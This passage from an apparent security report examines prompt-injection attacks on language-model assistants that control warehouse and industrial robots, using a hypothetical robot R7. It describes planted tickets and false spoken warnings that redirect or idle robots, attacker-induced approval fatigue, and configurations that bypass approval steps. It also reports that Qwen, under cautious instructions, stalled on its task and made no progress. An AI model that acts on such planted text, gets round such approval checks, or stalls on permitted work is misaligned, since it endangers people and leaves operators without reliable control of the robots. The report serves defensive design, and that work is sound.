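Neither gate can prevent an attacker from keeping R7 still by making the assistant stop proposing actions, because the gates then have nothing to reject. Steinberg and Gal also tested seven sets of standing instructions on the four models in their experiments with false spoken warnings.

With instructions to trust audio, the five most effective warnings stopped the simulated robot in an average of 67.6% of trials. Instructions to treat all audio as unreliable cut this to 11.7%. Under these instructions, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials but made no progress in 98%, and in most trials it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. Qwen often stalled even without an attack, and Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of the no-progress rate to the attack itself.

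Gemini did much better, with disruption in only 5% of trials. But the same instructions reduced responses to genuine hazards to below 7% in all four models, so the robots would also rarely stop for a true spoken warning.

The models were more easily misled when they could not check a claim. A false report of a fault inside the motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for a false report of a spill, which the camera image could contradict. A ticket about R7's wheel bearings would be similarly hard for an assistant to check. Two different warnings also worked better (96.7% on GPT-5-Nano) than the same warning given twice (69.4%). Steinberg and Gal suggest that models treat different warnings as independent confirmation. But several tickets may come from one attacker, so R7's software should not treat the number of warnings as evidence that they are true.

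The percentages come from simulated decisions based on speech, so they do not apply directly to tickets. If each planted ticket triggers a warning that staff need ten minutes to investigate, six tickets an hour could keep R7 parked all day. The company could reduce this downtime by checking reported motor faults against the motor's temperature reading and by blocking accounts that keep sending false reports. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and voice verification before text reaches the model, but did not test them.

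### When stopping is unsafe

Hafez and colleagues' proof assumes that the robot can brake and then stay there safely for as long as necessary. This is reasonable for a small robot in a laboratory, but R7 might stop in front of a fire exit. Ravichandran and colleagues include blocking an emergency exit among the harmful behaviours in their tests. A hospital robot that stops halfway through a delivery can also delay a patient's medicine.

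Robot arms have other hazards. ISO has separate headings for holding position, hazardous energy and movement without drive power. If an arm loses power while holding something heavy, its brakes have to keep the load from falling. If an arm has pinned someone against a wall, rescuers need a way to move the arm without restarting it. Hard braking can also throw a load off a vehicle.

R7 should still stop immediately when a person is in its path or someone presses the emergency button. A warning in a ticket rarely needs such a fast response. If R7 has not set off, the assistant can hold the job and ask the operator. If R7 is already moving and its own sensors show no fault, conventional software could send it to the nearest marked waiting place on a fixed list that the assistant can't edit. A false warning would still interrupt the delivery, but it would not leave R7 blocking the fire exit.

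## Human approval, network separation and official guidance

When R7's assistant holds a job and asks the operator what to do, the operator becomes one of the safeguards. How much protection the operator adds depends on what the screen shows and whether the assistant can reach the robot by another route. Security agencies and software makers have published advice on both points, but none of the documents measures how many attacks the recommended practices prevent.

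### What the security agencies recommend

The closest official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Operational technology means computers and networks, such as R7's fleet manager, that monitor or control physical equipment. The principles are voluntary.

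The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. Their reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer, so the advice applies even without an attack. The advice clearly covers whether R7 may enter an aisle where people are walking. It less clearly covers the choice between Bay 3 and Bay 5, which is normally a question of authority rather than safety.

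The agencies give much less space to prompt injection, naming it as an example of an AI-specific risk and referring readers to their advice on secure development, integration and testing. That advice includes access control, encryption and trials away from live equipment, but it has no rule about which sources of text may set a robot's destination.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. Recommendations from more passive systems can go through the site's existing process for managing changes. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), that process usually involves engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews, formal authorisation by management, and a full backup before and after the change. A proposal to raise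 R7's speed limit warrants this process, but it would take too long for a single tote delivery.

The December principles also call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual work, with thresholds for when to switch. R7's operator would need a way to start jobs at the fleet console with the assistant turned off, and would need to practise doing so, because the agencies expect people who rely on AI to lose manual skills. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines. If R7's assistant used the operator's account, an investigator would find an unwanted trip to Bay 5 logged as the operator's own decision.

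The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued with six agencies behind it in May 2026, covers agents in general. It recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. ROSA's demonstration did not meet the second recommendation, since the model apparently chose to ask before walking Spot forward but not before making it stand.

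Some of the May advice needs care when applied to R7. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, but if the assistant's software signs every tool call automatically, a valid signature shows only which program sent the call. A signed mission is stronger because the operator signs it. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but two agents that have read the same poisoned ticket could easily both approve Bay 5. The agencies also recommend retrieving documents to reduce made-up answers, while warning that outside data sources are a route for indirect injection, a conflict that an operator assistant can't avoid.

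The May guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for operational technology. In August, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to have a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency urged owners of operational technology in an October information sheet to verify users, devices and communications continuously. That would help against a stranger who impersonates R7's assistant but would do little against a planted ticket, because the genuine assistant sends the altered call from its usual computer with its usual credentials.

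### Zones, conduits and one-way copies

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, provides terms for describing how to separate the assistant from the robot. The IEC, the international body that publishes the series, describes a zone as a group of assets formed on the basis of risk. Zones communicate through conduits. The ISA, the engineering society that develops the series with the IEC, defines a channel as a specific link between assets. It defines a conduit as a logical grouping of channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements. After a risk assessment, the owner sets a target security level for each zone and conduit.

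R7's warehouse might have an office zone with the ticket system, the document store and the assistant, and a fleet zone with the fleet manager and the navigation software. The robot's safety-rated functions belong in a third zone, so that a fault or intruder in the fleet software can't reach them. The important design decision is what the conduit between the office and fleet zones may carry, and in which direction.

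A one-way conduit carries copies of R7's position, battery level and fault codes to the office zone and carries nothing back. A data diode enforces the one-way flow in hardware. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the operational network pushes data out, so that the AI system has no persistent access to that network. The assistant can answer "Where is R7?" from the copied data, but no model output can become a command. Even a fully successful injection can change only what the assistant tells people.

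The copy has practical drawbacks. The assistant can't request a fresh reading, and the fleet zone gets no confirmation that a record arrived. If the software exports R7's position every ten seconds and R7 is moving at 0.8 metres per second, the position the assistant reports can be off by eight metres. Exported robot logs still count as untrusted text in the office zone.

Connecting a tool for starting jobs adds a channel in the other direction, so text can again lead to robot motion. A firewall on that channel can limit which computer connects and which service it reaches. It will normally pass well-formed requests for Bay 3 and Bay 5 alike, because both go from the same sender to the same service. The conduit needs an authorization gate to tell them apart. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* argues that conduits generally need a more detailed account of their architecture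 and implementation, and an assistant's tool connection is a good example.

Every restriction takes some work away from the assistant and gives it back to a person.

| Connection to the fleet zone | What a planted ticket can still do | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mislead the operator about the ticket | Staff look up R7's status and start every job themselves |
| One-way copy of robot data | Mislead the operator about the ticket or the robot | Staff start every job, and live queries are impossible |
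| One-way copy, with drafts that stay in the office zone | Put a wrong value in a draft | Staff check each draft and enter it at the fleet console |
| Tool that can only start a job the operator has already approved in full | Start the job at a bad moment or prevent it | Staff approve each job beforehand and handle every change |
| Tool that accepts any bay and speed | Send R7 anywhere the fleet manager allows | None at first, though someone has to find tote 14 |

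Suppose the warehouse runs 200 jobs a day and an operator needs 30 seconds to enter each one. A one-way copy would then add 100 minutes of typing a day compared with an assistant that starts jobs itself. These numbers are invented, but a real site can measure its own in a morning. For a small fleet, the extra work may be too little to justify a tool connection.

Network separation can also fail without anyone noticing. CISA's zero-trust guidance warns that people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive access rules. An integrator who installs a connector such as ROS MCP Server on a laptop joined to both zones would create a path around the diode. The same guidance describes limiting vendors' remote connections to short maintenance windows. This is sensible, but a vendor's message stays in the ticket after the window closes, and the assistant may read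 it days later.

Operators also need emergency access when a login server or approval service is down. The US agencies call this non-negotiable and suggest tightly audited emergency accounts that expire. R7's assistant should never have the credentials for these accounts, because a ticket describing a convincing emergency could then lead it to bypass every other control.

NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026), written with partner agencies, sets out eight principles for connecting OT systems. It presents them as goals, not minimum requirements, so a warehouse can read all of this advice and still have an open tool connection.

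### Approval in Strands Robots

Where a tool connection does exist, a person can approve individual actions. Strands Robots is a software kit for controlling robots with language-model agents. According to Strands Labs' *Security considerations*, the software pauses an agent and asks the operator when the agent tries to send a command to the whole fleet or trigger a fleet-wide emergency stop. The operator's answer is sent separately from the model's tool call. Planted text can make the model add an "approved" field to its request, but the software ignores that field.

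By default, the approval step also covers commands and stops for a single robot, so R7's trip to Bay 5 would require approval. Only "y", "yes", "approve" or "approved" counts as consent, and an empty reply counts as refusal. The software also checks the contents of commands for problems such as excessive durations, and logs each request and decision.

The protection that human approval provides depends on settings and on the agent's other tools. A developer can narrow the list of actions that need approval or switch approval off, in which case the software logs a single warning. The list covers only actions in the tool that robots use to exchange messages. A separate tool can write directly to any serial port available to the process, and Strands Labs advises withholding it from agents that don't need it. In the toolkit's development mode, any device on the same network can command the fleet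 directly, bypassing the agent and the approval step.

Requiring approval for stops is debatable. It prevents the attack Steinberg and Gal studied, in which false warnings keep a robot idle, at least when the attacker needs the agent to send the stop. But when the agent has correctly noticed a hazard, a person must still answer before the stop is sent. If an ordinary script calls the emergency stop with no operator to ask, the software refuses to send it. This leaves the robots moving, although refusal is usually the safe response to a missing approval. Chepuri and Srivastava's separate policy for emergency actions avoids this problem, and Strands Labs tells users to maintain a physical emergency stop.

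### One confirmation for a whole program

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant for engineers who program PLCs (programmable logic controllers), the industrial computers that run machines such as conveyor belts. The assistant has four levels of access. At the first, it only answers questions, and at the second, it writes code in the chat. At the third, the engineer triggers compilation of the code, and at the fourth, the engineer must explicitly confirm before the program loads onto the controller.

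The team demonstrated it on one machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs into separate boxes. They have not yet evaluated it quantitatively, and the paper includes no tests with planted text.

This confirmation covers much more than one approval does in Strands Robots, because the machine keeps running a program once the engineer loads it, and a mistake can repeat with every disc. The assistant also retrieves signal lists, labels and existing programs, any of which could contain text written by an outsider. If a false note led it to write the wrong light threshold for red discs, the program would still compile, and an engineer who confirmed it for that reason would have checked only its syntax. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that checking whether a program works correctly takes tests with real hardware or an expert's review.

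### What R7's operator should see

Suppose a ticket leads R7's assistant to propose Bay 5 instead of Bay 3. A message such as "R7 is ready to complete its delivery. Approve?" would be accurate but useless, because it doesn't mention the changed destination. The operator needs to see the exact action, the field that changed and where the new value came from.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
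|---|---|
| Action | R7 carries tote 14 from Dock A |
| Changed field | Destination: Bay 3 → **Bay 5** |
| Unchanged limits | At most 0.8 m/s, before 14:30 |
| Origin of the new value | The assistant's tool call; no operator or trusted record supplied Bay 5 |
| Outside text the assistant had read | The vendor's message, with the account, the time and the exact sentence that mentions Bay 5 |
| Independent evidence | A current camera image of Bay 3 |

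Ordinary software should build this screen from the signed mission, the tool call and the provenance labels. The assistant should not summarise any of it, because a misled model could describe Bay 5 as the usual overflow bay. The screen lists the outside text that was in the prompt but doesn't identify which sentence led the assistant to choose Bay 5.

The vendor's sentence can also mislead a person. The screen should show it as plain text without working links. An operator who wants to check the closure should call a number from the company directory, not one from the ticket.

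The approval must also apply only to the call shown on the screen. If the assistant changes the speed afterwards, the operator should have to approve the call again. The assistant must not be able to answer the prompt itself, so the prompt must not appear in a browser that the assistant can control. A safe layout would offer "keep Bay 3", "change to Bay 5" and "hold the job", with the job on hold until the operator chooses.

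### Approval fatigue

People who approve a long run of harmless requests tend to check each one less carefully. CISA and its partners warn about over-reliance on AI and about false alarms that distract operators, but give no figures for how often a person catches a bad proposal. Researchers have studied over-reliance on automated aids for decades, particularly in aviation and medicine. Detection rates from those fields would not transfer directly to a warehouse console, where the screen, workload and attacker are different.

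The number of requests matters a lot. Suppose R7's warehouse runs 2,000 jobs in ten days. Staff have a good reason to change the destination in 40 of them, and a planted ticket changes it in one.

| When the software asks | Requests in ten days | Altered by an attacker | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every job | 2,000 | 1 | 5.6 hours at 10 seconds each |
| Only when a call differs from the signed mission | 41 | 1 | 41 minutes at one minute each |

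With the second arrangement, the operator can spend six times as long on each request and still save almost five hours. It relies on the authorization gate to detect every difference, and on operators having signed the right mission. If they signed 2,000 missions without reading them, the fatigue would just occur at the signing stage instead.

An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by planting text that makes the assistant ask for approval repeatedly. Strands Robots allows up to 30 commands a minute to individual robots, or one every two seconds, which is far too fast for careful review. Refused requests don't count towards the limit, so that an operator who refuses many can still send an emergency stop. But as described, the limit may not restrict repeated requests that the operator refuses. For R7, the software could put the job on hold after two refusals and send the ticket to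 a supervisor.

A company can measure how often its own operators catch altered requests by mixing some into a normal shift's work on a practice console. If operators caught 45 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The altered requests should be rare, as they would be in real work, because people who expect one on every second screen will look harder than they normally do.

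### Duties on makers in the European Union

Two EU laws place binding duties on manufacturers. The dates here are from the laws as adopted, and later amendments may have changed them.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must design machinery so that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. They must also protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. These requirements would cover a poisoned ticket that disabled R7's speed limit, but probably not one that caused a safe delivery to the wrong bay, because nobody would be in danger.

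The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products with digital elements. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include a cybersecurity risk assessment, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates throughout a support period that is normally at least five years.

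A missing permission check in a commercial operator assistant appears to be a vulnerability under the Act. It is less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow planted text counts as one, since no update can fully remove it. The Act applies to products that companies place on the market, so an assistant that a warehouse builds only for its own use may fall outside it, even if it can move the same robots.
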